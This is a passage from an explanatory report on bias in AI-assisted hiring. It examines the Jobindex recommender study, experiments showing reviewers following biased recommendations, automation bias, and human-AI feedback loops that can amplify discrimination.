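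The models also learned less than they would have in real use. After each batch, they could add outcomes only for people whom both the model and a recruiter had picked. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that picks 50 theatre graduates when recruiters interviewed only five of them. With five outcomes instead of 50, the model stays uncertain for longer and keeps giving theatre graduates a large bonus. If those five were also the best of the 50, the model will overrate the rest.

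This affects how to interpret the 24.3 per cent figure. The exploring model's Black and Hispanic share did not decline over the 16 months, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the people it picked were doing well enough. But they also report no evidence that either model learned during that time. The share would also have stayed level if the bonus persisted because the data were missing.

Li and colleagues simulated outcomes for every applicant so that they could study learning with complete data. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of success rose steadily through 2018 until all of them would have got the job. The exploring model learned this much sooner than the standard one, which had picked too few Black applicants for the change to show in its data. When White or Asian applicants improved, the standard model learned quickly because it was already picking many of them for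 interviews. When Black or Hispanic applicants' chances fell, the exploring model picked far fewer of them but kept testing a few. These simulations show how the rule works, but not how much difference it would make at a real firm.

A more basic problem, as at Cowgill's company, is that the label depends on interviewers who may be biased. Suppose interviewers pass 20 per cent of White applicants and only 10 per cent of equally able Black applicants. The exploring model will interview more Black applicants at first, and the extra outcomes will give it a more precise estimate of their pass rate, which is 10 per cent. Its bonus for them will then shrink and it will stop picking them. Exploration can therefore correct for having too few interviews but not for unfair ones. Li and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as a test of whether a model can improve decisions by the firm's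 own standards. The low success rate of Black and Hispanic interviewees could result from such bias or from recruiters picking the wrong people from those groups, and the records aren't enough to separate the two.

### Changing the rule while the recruiters stay

Even with these doubts, the comparison isolates the effect of the selection rule unusually well. The two models started with the same records, label and predictions, but one would have given Black and Hispanic applicants almost six times as many interviews as the other. The recruiters' number fell between the two, so knowing only whether a person or a model had screened the applicants would not show which groups got fewer interviews. The label mattered too, since a model that copied the recruiters' choices picked weaker candidates than one that predicted hires.

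The borderline cases show that this holds when people keep the final say. Suppose the company had left its recruiters in charge and asked them only to be more generous to applicants with high scores and stricter with the rest. Among borderline applicants, 13.9 per cent of those with low scores from the standard model were Black or Hispanic, compared with 4.5 per cent of those with high scores. Recruiters who followed the standard model's advice would have interviewed fewer Black and Hispanic people, even though they made every decision themselves. With the exploring model, 6.9 per cent of low scorers and 9.8 per cent of high scorers were Black or Hispanic, a difference in the opposite direction but small enough to be chance.

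## Jobindex: recruiters, a recommender, and the two together

Li and colleagues could only estimate what recruiters would have done with a model's advice. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, recruiters have worked with a recommender since 2023 and are free to ignore it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) uses the company's logs to compare three groups of candidates: those at the top of the recommender's list, those recruiters chose on their own, and those recruiters chose after looking at the list. Women were under-represented in all three groups. The gap was widest in the recommender's list and narrowest when recruiters used the list and then searched for themselves.

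### How the list fits into a recruiter's work

Companies pay Jobindex to find people for their vacancies. A recruiter picks a vacancy from a queue, searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people, and writes to them to suggest they apply. Jobindex tells its recruiters to contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy. On average, they see about 106 CVs in their results and contact 23 people.

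Before the recruiter starts searching, the software proposes 100 candidates. It uses a cross-encoder, a model that processes a job advertisement and a CV together and scores how well they match. The recruiter can examine the list and pick people from it before searching the database with keywords and filters such as education or location, or skip the list and start with the search. Recruiters used the list for 37,070 of the 58,765 vacancies in the study, or 63 per cent.

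The search results show a person's current role, education, experience and skills, but not their name, photograph, date of birth or gender. Jobindex removed names and photographs from the results in September 2021. It also stopped asking new jobseekers for their age and gender, so that recruiters couldn't take them into account.

### Training on candidates' replies

People who receive a message from a recruiter can reply whether they are interested, and Jobindex trained the recommender on these replies. *An Exploration of Sentence-Pair Classification for Algorithmic Recruiting* (2023) describes the method, which further trains the language model BERT on past matches and mismatches between CVs and jobs.

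A candidate's reply is an outcome label because it comes after the recruiter's choice, but it records interest, not ability. It is also noisy. *Effectiveness of job title based embeddings on résumé to job ad recommendation* (Kaya and Bogers, 2021) describes an earlier set of Jobindex data in which recruiters contacted an average of 18.4 people per job. Of these, 10.9 didn't answer, 5.1 said no and 2.4 said yes. A "no" could mean that the person didn't want that job, didn't want to work for that company, or had already found work elsewhere.

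Only people whom a recruiter had contacted could reply, so recruiters had already determined who could supply a label. According to Jobindex's *FairMatch project for fair recruiting*, the company's matching data covers about 100,000 jobs that its consultants matched by hand over ten years. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned bias from the period when recruiters still saw names and photographs.

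The 2026 study doesn't test this. Its data begin in April 2023, well after the change, and Jobindex never retrained the model during the study. A direct test would be to train one version of the model on replies from before September 2021 and another on later replies, then compare the lists they produce.

The definition of a mismatch affects how much of the recruiters' bias could reach the model. Suppose recruiters contacted 60 men and 40 equally suitable women, and a quarter of each group said yes. If the mismatches are the people who said no, men make up 60 per cent of both the matches and the mismatches, so gender doesn't help the model tell them apart. If the mismatches are random CVs from a database that is half female, men make up 60 per cent of the matches but only 50 per cent of the mismatches, and the model learns to favour men. Even if recruiters choose fairly whom to contact, the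 model will recommend fewer women for a certain kind of job if women are less likely than men to say yes to it.

### Who reached the shortlist

The study covers 27 months, from April 2023 to July 2025, in which recruiters made about 1.35 million contacts. For each month, Kaya and Bogers calculated the ratio of women's selection rate to men's.

A ratio of 0.813 means that if recruiters contacted 100 of every 1,000 men in the database, they contacted about 81 of every 1,000 women. To compare the software with the recruiters, the researchers took as many people from the top of each machine-ranked list as the recruiter had contacted for that vacancy.

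| Who chose the candidates | Mean female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|
| Recommender alone (top of its list) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list (all contacts) | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from searching afterwards | 0.876 |

If the database held equal numbers of men and women, a shortlist of 23 people would include about 9.5 women at the recommender's ratio, 10.3 at the ratio for recruiters alone and 10.6 at the ratio for both together. Using both together therefore adds roughly one woman in every four shortlists compared with recruiters alone.

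The paper's text reports a statistically significant gap of 0.063 between joint and human-only recruiting, but the means in its table differ by only 0.041. The correct difference between searches by recruiters who skipped the list and later searches by those who used it is 0.063, so the paper may have repeated that figure by mistake.

### Whether looking at the list made recruiters fairer

Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of recruiters and software is "more than the sum of its parts". But recruiters chose whether to use the recommender's list for each vacancy, often based on the job's apparent difficulty and industry, so vacancies were not randomly assigned to the two conditions. An earlier analysis by Kaya and Bogers, according to a summary carried by the NERDS research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, found that ingrained habits and distrust of AI initially limited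 use of the recommender. The vacancies where recruiters used it may therefore differ from the others in ways that also affect the gender ratio.

The vacancies where recruiters used the software's list did differ from those where they skipped it. The software produced a list for every vacancy, whether or not the recruiter looked at it. The ratio at the top of the lists was 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters went on to use the list, compared with 0.699 for all vacancies. This implies a ratio of about 0.68 where they skipped it, if each vacancy counts equally.

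| | Top of the machine's list | People recruiters contacted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| List used | 0.710 | 0.854 | 0.144 |
| List skipped | about 0.68 | 0.813 | about 0.13 |

No recruiter had influenced the figures in the first column, so the difference of about 0.03 between them must come from the vacancies or the month in which they arose. That difference is most of the 0.041 by which the joint process beat recruiters alone. In both groups, recruiters contacted relatively more women than the software would have, by almost the same margin. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that recruiters' choices narrowed the gap in the software's list, but weak evidence that looking at the list made recruiters fairer.

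Kaya and Bogers also point to the high ratio of women to men, 0.876, in the searches that followed the list, which they interpret as a benefit of examining it. A change in the order of work could produce the same pattern. Suppose a recruiter working alone would contact 11 men and nine women from a database with equal numbers of men and women, a ratio of 0.82. If she looks at the list first, she finds three of those men and two of those women on it. Her search then adds the other eight men and seven women, a ratio of 0.875. She has contacted the same 20 people, but her search looks fairer because the group she found on the list had a higher proportion of men.

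The means also suggest that only about a quarter of the contacts in the joint process came from the list, because the overall ratio (0.854) is much closer to the ratio for searches (0.876) than to the ratio for the list (0.791). Screeners at Cowgill's company mostly agreed with the algorithm's recommendation when they knew it, whereas Jobindex's recruiters seem to have treated the list as a starting point. Their selections from the list had a slightly lower ratio than the selections of recruiters who never looked at it (0.791 against 0.813), even though the machine lists were less skewed for the vacancies where recruiters used them.

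### Why recruiters contacted more women than the software proposed

When recruiters used the list, the ratio rose at each step, from 0.734 among the CVs they saw to 0.783 among those they opened and 0.854 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer scrutiny, and suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, consciously or not. Recruiters couldn't see anyone's gender, though they could sometimes have guessed it from the rest of the CV.

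They may also have contacted more women without thinking about gender. If the software underrates women, those who still make the list will tend to be better qualified than the men ranked beside them. A recruiter who judged only skills and experience would then pick more of the women. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent measure of how well each candidate suited the job, and Jobindex doesn't even know which of the people it contacts are hired.

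If scrutiny does help, rushing should make things worse. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy in busy periods, and Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the ratio varied so much from month to month. They don't report testing this.

Their explanation for the improvement over time is weaker. The joint process became fairer during the 27 months, and they suggest this happened because recruiters learned the list's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio in the software's untouched lists for the same vacancies also rose significantly, which recruiters' learning can't explain. The model didn't change, so the CVs or the vacancies must have changed.

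Differences between individual recruiters accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variation in the ratio. Kaya and Bogers think this may be because everyone used the same search engine. Because recruiters differed so little, Jobindex couldn't close the gap by retraining a few of them.

### Unequal contact or different occupations

Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic disparity, a term for a selection-rate ratio among qualified people only. But their main analysis counts everyone with a CV online as qualified, so the measure there is an ordinary selection-rate ratio.

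This matters because men and women work in different fields. Suppose the database has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 800 men and 200 women in technical work and the reverse in care work. Recruiters have more technical vacancies to fill, so they contact 20 per cent of each gender in technical work and 10 per cent of each in care work. In total they contact 180 men and 120 women, or 0.67 women for every man, although they treat men and women alike within each field.

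Another figure in the study suggests that something like this contributed to the recommender's gap. When recruiters skipped its list and used the ordinary keyword search, the CVs they saw had a ratio of 0.687, almost the same as the estimated 0.68 at the top of the recommender's lists for those vacancies. The search engine had no AI-based ranking, so it couldn't have learned a preference from recruiters' past choices, although recruiters did choose the search terms. The recommender may have learned some bias, but the similarity makes it less certain that old photographs and names explain its low ratio.

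Kaya and Bogers also compared men and women within each of 87 job categories. In about 85 per cent of the categories, women were less likely than men to be contacted. The table shows some of the categories where most CVs belong to one gender.

| Category | Share of CVs | Mean female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications and data communication | 76% men | 0.37 |
| Iron and metal | 81% men | 0.49 |
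| Electrician | 81% men | 0.59 |
| Executive management and boards | 75% men | 1.39 |
| Childcare | 64% women | 0.73 |
| Nurse and midwife | 71% women | 0.87 |
| Secretary and reception | 78% women | 1.01 |
| Medical secretary | 88% women | 2.43 |

Each ratio compares women with men in the same category, so the shortage of women in a trade can't explain these ratios. A woman whose CV came under "electrician" was 59 per cent as likely to be contacted as a man in that category. The ratio was below 1 in nine of the ten most male-dominated categories. Among the ten most female-dominated categories, it was below 1 in five and above 1 in five.

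Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may know about the gender imbalance in an occupation and overcompensate for it. That could explain why men did well in childcare, but not why recruiters contacted relatively fewer women in male-dominated trades, where overcompensating would have meant contacting relatively more.

Even these comparisons control only roughly for qualifications. A category such as construction includes people with very different skills, and Jobindex's software assigns CVs to categories automatically. The figures also combine vacancies where recruiters used the list with those where they skipped it, so they can't show whether using the list helped or harmed women in any particular occupation.

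Controlling more strictly for qualifications would create another problem, because someone has to decide who is qualified. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (Kaya and Bogers, 2025) reports interviews with 40 recruiters, other Jobindex staff, jobseekers and client companies. Most interviewees wanted to compare shortlists with the pool of qualified candidates, which is why the later study used this measure. But one sales employee wanted to count personality as a qualification, and another wanted to include cultural fit. If men are more likely to be judged a good fit, a ratio calculated only among people who "fit" would hide that bias. Kaya and Bogers add that even skills and experience may reflect women's unequal opportunities in the past.

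### Inferred gender and the company's interest

Jobindex's records include a self-reported gender for about 41 per cent of CVs. Kaya and Bogers inferred gender from first names for another 36 per cent, using a table of about 600,000 names and self-reported genders. In tests on people whose gender was known, the method was almost always right when it assigned a gender. They repeated the analysis with only self-reported gender and found the same trends, so wrong guesses are unlikely to explain the results.

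A greater concern is that the method could not assign a gender to almost 23 per cent of CVs, because the first name was blank or absent from the table. Names missing from the table may be more common among people from abroad, so the study could miss a disadvantage that falls mainly on immigrant women.

It also doesn't cover age or ethnicity. When the researchers surveyed 246 jobseekers to find people to interview, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and the reason they suspected most often was age.

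The study was not independent of Jobindex, because Kaya works there and he alone had access to the dataset. IT University of Copenhagen's *AI driven job matching has a bias problem* reports that he divides his time between the company and the university, and quotes him on the project's "huge potential for Jobindex' business". The university lists Jobindex as the lead partner in the project, which has a public grant of 1.24 million kroner. A finding that recruiters do best with the company's software is commercially useful to Jobindex. The study also includes unflattering results, such as the software's low ratio and the gaps in most occupations, but outside researchers can't check the figures without the data.

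### Features that may have helped

Hiding names and photographs removes the most obvious cues to a candidate's age and gender. At Jobindex, some of the pressure to use those cues comes from clients. Staff told Kaya and Bogers that some companies didn't want recent graduates or people close to retirement, and some preferred not to hire women who had small children or might take maternity leave. Such requests are harder to follow when recruiters can't see a candidate's age or gender, though dates of education and gaps in employment can still give clues. Because Jobindex hid these details throughout the study, the results can't show how much difference this made, or whether recruiters would have contacted as many women if they had seen names.

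Because the list was optional, recruiters could also skip it when the recommendations looked poor. They then had to find suitable people themselves, which kept them practising the judgement they needed to review the software's suggestions. A compulsory list might have led recruiters to defer to the software more, but the study didn't include one.

Recruiters' freedom to search beyond the list probably mattered most. In the interviews, one recruiter said they might lose concentration around the twentieth CV, and an HR manager said she would stop after finding 30 qualified people even if the next page held just as many. Someone who worked this way with only the software's list would leave much of the decision to its ranking. At Jobindex, recruiters could run a new search and find a woman the software had left out of its 100 candidates. About three quarters of their contacts apparently came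 from such searches, which had the highest ratio in the study.

Contacting more women didn't appear to make the shortlists less useful. Vacancies with a higher female-to-male ratio tended to have a very slightly higher share of positive replies (correlation 0.067). A positive reply means only that the candidate was interested, and the companies still had to decide whom to interview and hire.

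## The University of Washington experiment: reviewers given biased recommendations

At Jobindex, Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters contacted relatively more women than the software proposed. But the recruiters could ignore the list and search for other people, and the study did not vary how biased the list was. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave reviewers a fixed group of candidates, along with simulated software recommendations whose racial bias they had set in advance. Reviewers who showed no clear racial preference on their own usually chose whichever group the recommendations favoured.

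### Four minutes to choose three people

The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and had usable data from 528. Each participant did four screening tasks. In each task, they received a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. The 16 occupations included housekeeper, usher, nurse practitioner and sales engineer. Half of the occupations paid about $30,000 to $35,000 a year and half paid $110,000 to $135,000, which Wilson and colleagues call low-status and high-status jobs respectively.

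Two of the candidates were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. Their names and memberships in student or cultural societies indicated their race. To make these four about equally qualified, the researchers had ChatGPT write eight work histories for each job, asked 40 people to rate them, and kept the four with the most similar ratings. The fifth candidate's résumé was for a different occupation. Anyone who rejected him had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often White candidates were the majority of those chosen.

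The first task came without recommendations. In the other three, which came in random order, a green tick or a red cross showed whether the software recommended each candidate:

- Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate.
- Moderately biased advice was modelled on three real language models, which had ranked versions of the same résumés. For high-status jobs it favoured White candidates 74 per cent of the time on average, or the other group equally often when the researchers reversed it.
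- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

The researchers discarded 345 of the 2,300 tasks (15 per cent) because participants chose the unqualified man, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526.

### How closely choices followed the advice

The table shows the estimated probability that a participant chose a majority of White candidates.

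| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.493 | 0.414 |
| Neutral | 0.488 | 0.537 |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 0.904 | 0.848 |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 0.250 | 0.227 |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0.093 | 0.138 |

With moderate bias, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the advice did. Matching rates don't show that people followed each recommendation, but the severe cases are easier to interpret because all the advice in each case favoured one group. If some participants followed it and the rest chose as they would have without it, about 81 per cent must have followed it for high-status jobs, whichever group it favoured. For low-status jobs, the estimates are 74 per cent when the advice favoured White candidates and 67 per cent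 when it favoured the others. Because the advice swayed participants in both directions, fairer advice might also make choices fairer. A European Commission experiment helps to test this idea.

These probabilities can be converted into selection rates. When recommendations for high-status jobs were severely biased towards White candidates, participants chose about 95 per cent of the White candidates and 55 per cent of the equally qualified others, a selection-rate ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias the ratio was 0.71, still below 0.8. The ratio could not have fallen below 0.5, because participants who avoided the unqualified man had to choose at least one non-White candidate.

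In a University of Washington article, Wilson says that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". But severe bias changed participants' choices more than moderate bias did, even though they followed the severely biased recommendations less exactly. Each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, so they had little chance to notice a pattern. A recruiter who sees hundreds of such sets might become suspicious. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people relied less on recommendations when they noticed the bias.

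### Distrust of the advice, and a test of unconscious bias

Participants who rated the recommendations as poor after the tasks had still been influenced by them. For high-status jobs, recommendations severely biased in favor of non-White candidates lowered these participants' probability of choosing mostly White candidates by 44.6 percentage points compared with no recommendations.

Participants who said the advice was unimportant showed a less consistent pattern. Their choices moved by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49.3 points when it went against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people find stereotypical bias easier to recognise. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and each participant gave one rating for all the recommendations together. Still, the results suggest that an employer can't tell from recruiters'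 opinions of a tool whether it influences them.

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words such as "capable" or "unskilled", and some employers use it in bias training. The university reports that bias dropped 13 per cent among those who took it first. The evidence for this is weak because, although the effect of taking the test first differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

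The 13 per cent refers to a greater preference for Black candidates in high-status jobs. The paper also reports no significant evidence that the test changed how people responded to the recommendations. The test may have made their choices less stereotypical without making them less influenced by the software.

### When following the advice costs nothing

The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the software's advice without choosing weaker ones. If they couldn't tell which résumés were stronger in four minutes, it was reasonable to use its recommendation to break the tie. The experiment is good evidence that a machine's bias can decide close cases, but it doesn't show that reviewers would reject a clearly better candidate to follow a machine's recommendation. Participants did avoid the unqualified man in 85 per cent of tasks, but the software never recommended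 him, so they didn't have to overrule it.

The participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not select them for recruitment experience. About 39 per cent reported a little experience in hiring or managing people. Hiring experience didn't help predict who followed the advice, but this sample provides little evidence about career recruiters, who may have to defend their shortlists to a manager.

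### Professional recruiters and the cost of checking

For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew who qualified. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with a tool that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or over 99 per cent of the time, and told those with the tool how accurate it was. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus.

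His theory is that people check a machine only when checking seems worth the effort. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a careful check always gives the right answer but the effort subtracts 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.8. If the tool is right 75 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.75, so she checks and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, she follows it without checking and makes mistakes in 15 per cent of cases, so the more accurate tool leads to worse decisions.

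The table gives estimates for the 32 applications that followed a practice period.

| Tool | Followed its advice | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85 per cent tool spent less time than those with the 75 per cent tool, but not significantly less than those with no tool. The weaker tool seems to have made people more careful, while the better one changed their effort little. The number of clicks, another measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

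The weaker tool's advantage in accuracy is also uncertain, because the difference in correct decisions was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision.

These recruiters did not follow the tools blindly. They rejected about 15 per cent of the nearly perfect tool's recommendations, almost always wrongly. With the tool that was 85 per cent accurate, they were right only 74 per cent of the time, so the tool would have done better alone. Reviewers can therefore defer too much in some cases and too little in others.

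Dell'Acqua measured accuracy, not discrimination, but his theory suggests a risk for fairness. If a tool is usually right but underrates one group, its good record may lead reviewers to give it little scrutiny, and that group may be too small to affect the record much.

### Which models' bias people adopted

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) compared how people responded to different models. Participants read eight real biographies, four from a target occupation, such as surgeon, and four from a similar one, such as physician, and had to choose the four from the target occupation. Each set had equal numbers of men and women from each occupation.

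Some participants worked without recommendations. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler model that used the words in each biography, or from a random process. The recommendations looked the same on screen in each case and came with no explanation.

The table shows the rate at which women were correctly identified minus the rate for men, in percentage points. A negative number means men were correctly identified more often.

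| | Surgeon | Paralegal |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | −6 | +9 |
| Word-based model alone | −16 | +23 |
| People with the word-based model | −16 | +15 |
| Neural network alone | −7 | +11 |
| People with the neural network | −3 | +3 |

People who used the word-based model had larger gaps than people working alone. The gaps shrank with the neural network, even though the network itself had a statistically significant bias in both occupations. The combined process can therefore be less biased than either the person or the model alone, so an employer needs to test them together.

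When the word-based model was wrong, people made the same choice as the model 70 to 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 66 per cent for the neural network. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to make sense of, but this is hard to confirm because participants saw no explanations. The simpler model's mistakes may just have looked more plausible.

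People given random recommendations favoured male surgeons by 13 points, even though the recommendations themselves had a gap of only 4 points. Some of the bias among people who used the word-based model may therefore not have come from the model.

### Attention, effort and warnings

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

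A ranking can influence reviewers by directing their attention. In *The application of AI in digital HRM* (2024), Malin, Fleiß and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A simulated AI had ranked the applicants and misplaced three in each list. Participants looked most often at the applicants near the top. In 31 of the 186 selections, they opened no detailed information, and all 31 contained errors.

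Some participants had read that they were responsible for the decision and would have to justify it, while others had read that the system might make mistakes. Those warned about mistakes opened more details, but neither message changed the relationship between how evenly people searched and how well they chose.

Extra work also discourages people from correcting an AI. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply the right figure for each error they flagged. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, while a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. The same problem could arise in hiring software if recruiters have to write an explanation only when they disagree with a score.

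### How a recommendation becomes a human label

Reviewers' deference to recommendations can also affect the next model. When a recruiter accepts a recommendation, the system may record only that she shortlisted the candidate. A vendor that trains on shortlisting decisions will then use her choice as an example for the model to imitate, even though she was partly following the software's recommendation.

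The following two-round example is invented, but its deference rate of 80 per cent is close to the 81 per cent estimated from the Washington results. Reviewers with no racial preference of their own choose one candidate from each of 1,000 pairs. Each pair consists of one White and one Black candidate who are equally qualified.

In the first round, the software recommends the White candidate in 740 pairs. Reviewers follow 80 per cent of these recommendations, choosing 592 White candidates. In the remaining 200 pairs, they decide for themselves and choose 100 White candidates. The records attribute all 692 choices of White candidates to reviewers.

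The vendor trains a new model on those records. The candidates in each pair differ only in race, and reviewers chose the White candidate more often, so the model ranks the White candidate first every time. In the second round, reviewers follow the model's ranking in 800 pairs and split their choices evenly in the other 200.

| Out of 1,000 pairs | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommends the White candidate | 740 | 1,000 |
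| Reviewers would choose the White candidate without advice | 500 | 500 |
| Reviewers choose the White candidate | 692 | 900 |
| Reviewers' choice matches the software's | 900 | 900 |

The vendor could truthfully say that its model learned from human decisions and that reviewers agree with it 90 per cent of the time, but without seeing the advice, reviewers would agree only half the time. If the vendor tests the new model on the second round's choices, the model will score 90 per cent, while one that ignores race will score 50 per cent. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes this problem in recommender systems generally, where feedback on recommended items can increase bias when developers train on it and distort evaluation when they add it to the test data.

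The bias grows in this example because the new model turns reviewers' tendency to choose White candidates into a fixed rule. If the model instead recommended White candidates in 692 pairs, as often as reviewers had chosen them, reviewers would choose White candidates in about 654 pairs in the second round, and the bias would gradually fade. Real candidates also differ in ability, so a model can learn from more than race.

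Deference also makes reviewers' mistakes more alike. In Cowgill's theory, a model can learn from interviews that reviewers grant by accident. Reviewers who follow the same recommendations will grant fewer of these. Beck and colleagues cite research on data labelling in which people who started from a machine's suggestions made more systematic errors than people working alone. They also warn that when reviewers have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement can overstate the quality of the labels.

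### Experiments on the feedback loop

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested much of this loop with a simpler task. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. A neural network trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time. New participants who worked with the network answered "more sad" 50 per cent of the time at first and 61 per cent by the last block of trials, even though they gave these answers before seeing the network's on each trial. Participants who worked with other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such increase.

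The researchers also found that the network exaggerated the bias when it had no other pattern to learn. When they trained it on accurate answers with a 3 per cent bias, it reproduced that bias without increasing it, but when the answers were random apart from the bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The model in the second round of the hiring example also exaggerates the bias, because race is the only pattern in the choices it learned from.

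In another of their experiments, people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of which showed White men. Participants picked a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing the pictures and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* similarly reports that simulated biased AI strengthened people's existing stereotypes about White men and women.

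These experiments support the individual steps of the loop better than the loop as a whole. Glickman and Sharot did not train another network on the second group's answers, and judging faces is very different from choosing employees. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites the Washington results and argues that biased choices will enter the data for later models. How much this happens in hiring will depend on how often vendors retrain, which decisions they use as labels, and how many candidates recruiters find without the software.

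An employer could measure the effect as Cowgill did, by hiding the software's recommendations for a random sample of applicants and comparing how often reviewers agree with the software when they see its advice and when they don't. Decisions made without the advice would also be better training labels, though they could still contain the reviewers' own bias.

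## Experiments in which reviewers were given fairer recommendations

Participants in the Washington experiment usually chose whichever racial group the software favoured, so fairer software might lead to fairer choices. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that the professionals followed a discriminatory system just as often as a fair one, and followed neither closely.

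### Hiring people to add up numbers

To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023 and gave them two tasks. In one, people had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a loan worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The sums represented work in the hiring scenario, and the repayments represented reliability in the lending scenario.

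The researchers then trained models to predict who would be in the top 30 per cent at each task. The "generic" models used age, gender, nationality, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, although income could still act as a proxy for gender. In the hiring scenario, the generic model was right 91 per cent of the time and the fair one 85 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for a model that rejected everyone. The researchers caution that they had no separate test data, so these figures may be too high.

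Both kinds of model were trained on outcome labels, not reviewers' ratings, but the generic models still strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no advice, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one. The screen showed six facts about each applicant, with plus and minus signs for how the system rated each fact, and an overall grade. Those in human resources earned money for every correct sum completed by one of the people they had hired, which gave them an incentive to pick good workers.

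### How often the professionals followed the advice

Even when the overall grades of two applicants differed by two points, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time. That is the rate expected if they followed the grades in about one choice in ten and split evenly on the rest. The same calculation gives roughly eight in ten under severe bias in the Washington experiment. A better grade still raised an applicant's chances after the researchers accounted for the facts it was based on.

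Most participants would have earned significantly more if they had always followed either system's advice, but those who received advice earned no more than those who did not.

The Joint Research Centre's summaries emphasise different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that participants "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were equally likely to follow either system. Both are accurate, but the second could suggest that people followed the discriminatory system closely.

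The researchers also told participants with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair system that relying on it would prevent this. Those who were warned didn't follow their system any less than the others did, so telling reviewers about a tool's bias may not be enough to protect applicants from it.

### What happened to the gender and nationality gaps

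Without advice, participants favoured women over otherwise identical men, and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not reduce the nationality bias.

Even a little deference to biased advice can reverse a small preference. Suppose participants without advice would choose the woman in 52 of every 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If they let advice that always favoured the man decide ten of those pairs, they would choose about 47 women. If the advice were neutral, they would still choose almost 52. The fair system's effect is therefore hard to explain by deference alone. Participants may have paid less attention to gender because the screen marked it as irrelevant, or the original gap may have been small enough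 to be obscured by random variation.

Before the task, participants said which kinds of applicant they favoured. Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. These stated preferences predicted people's choices equally well with the fair system, the generic system and no system. The fair advice changed the average choice, but not the difference between the choices of participants who preferred men and those who preferred women.

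Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic system more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. People who ignored the advice would produce the same pattern, because choosing by their own preferences would lead them to the same candidates the system recommended.

### What the professionals said about their employers

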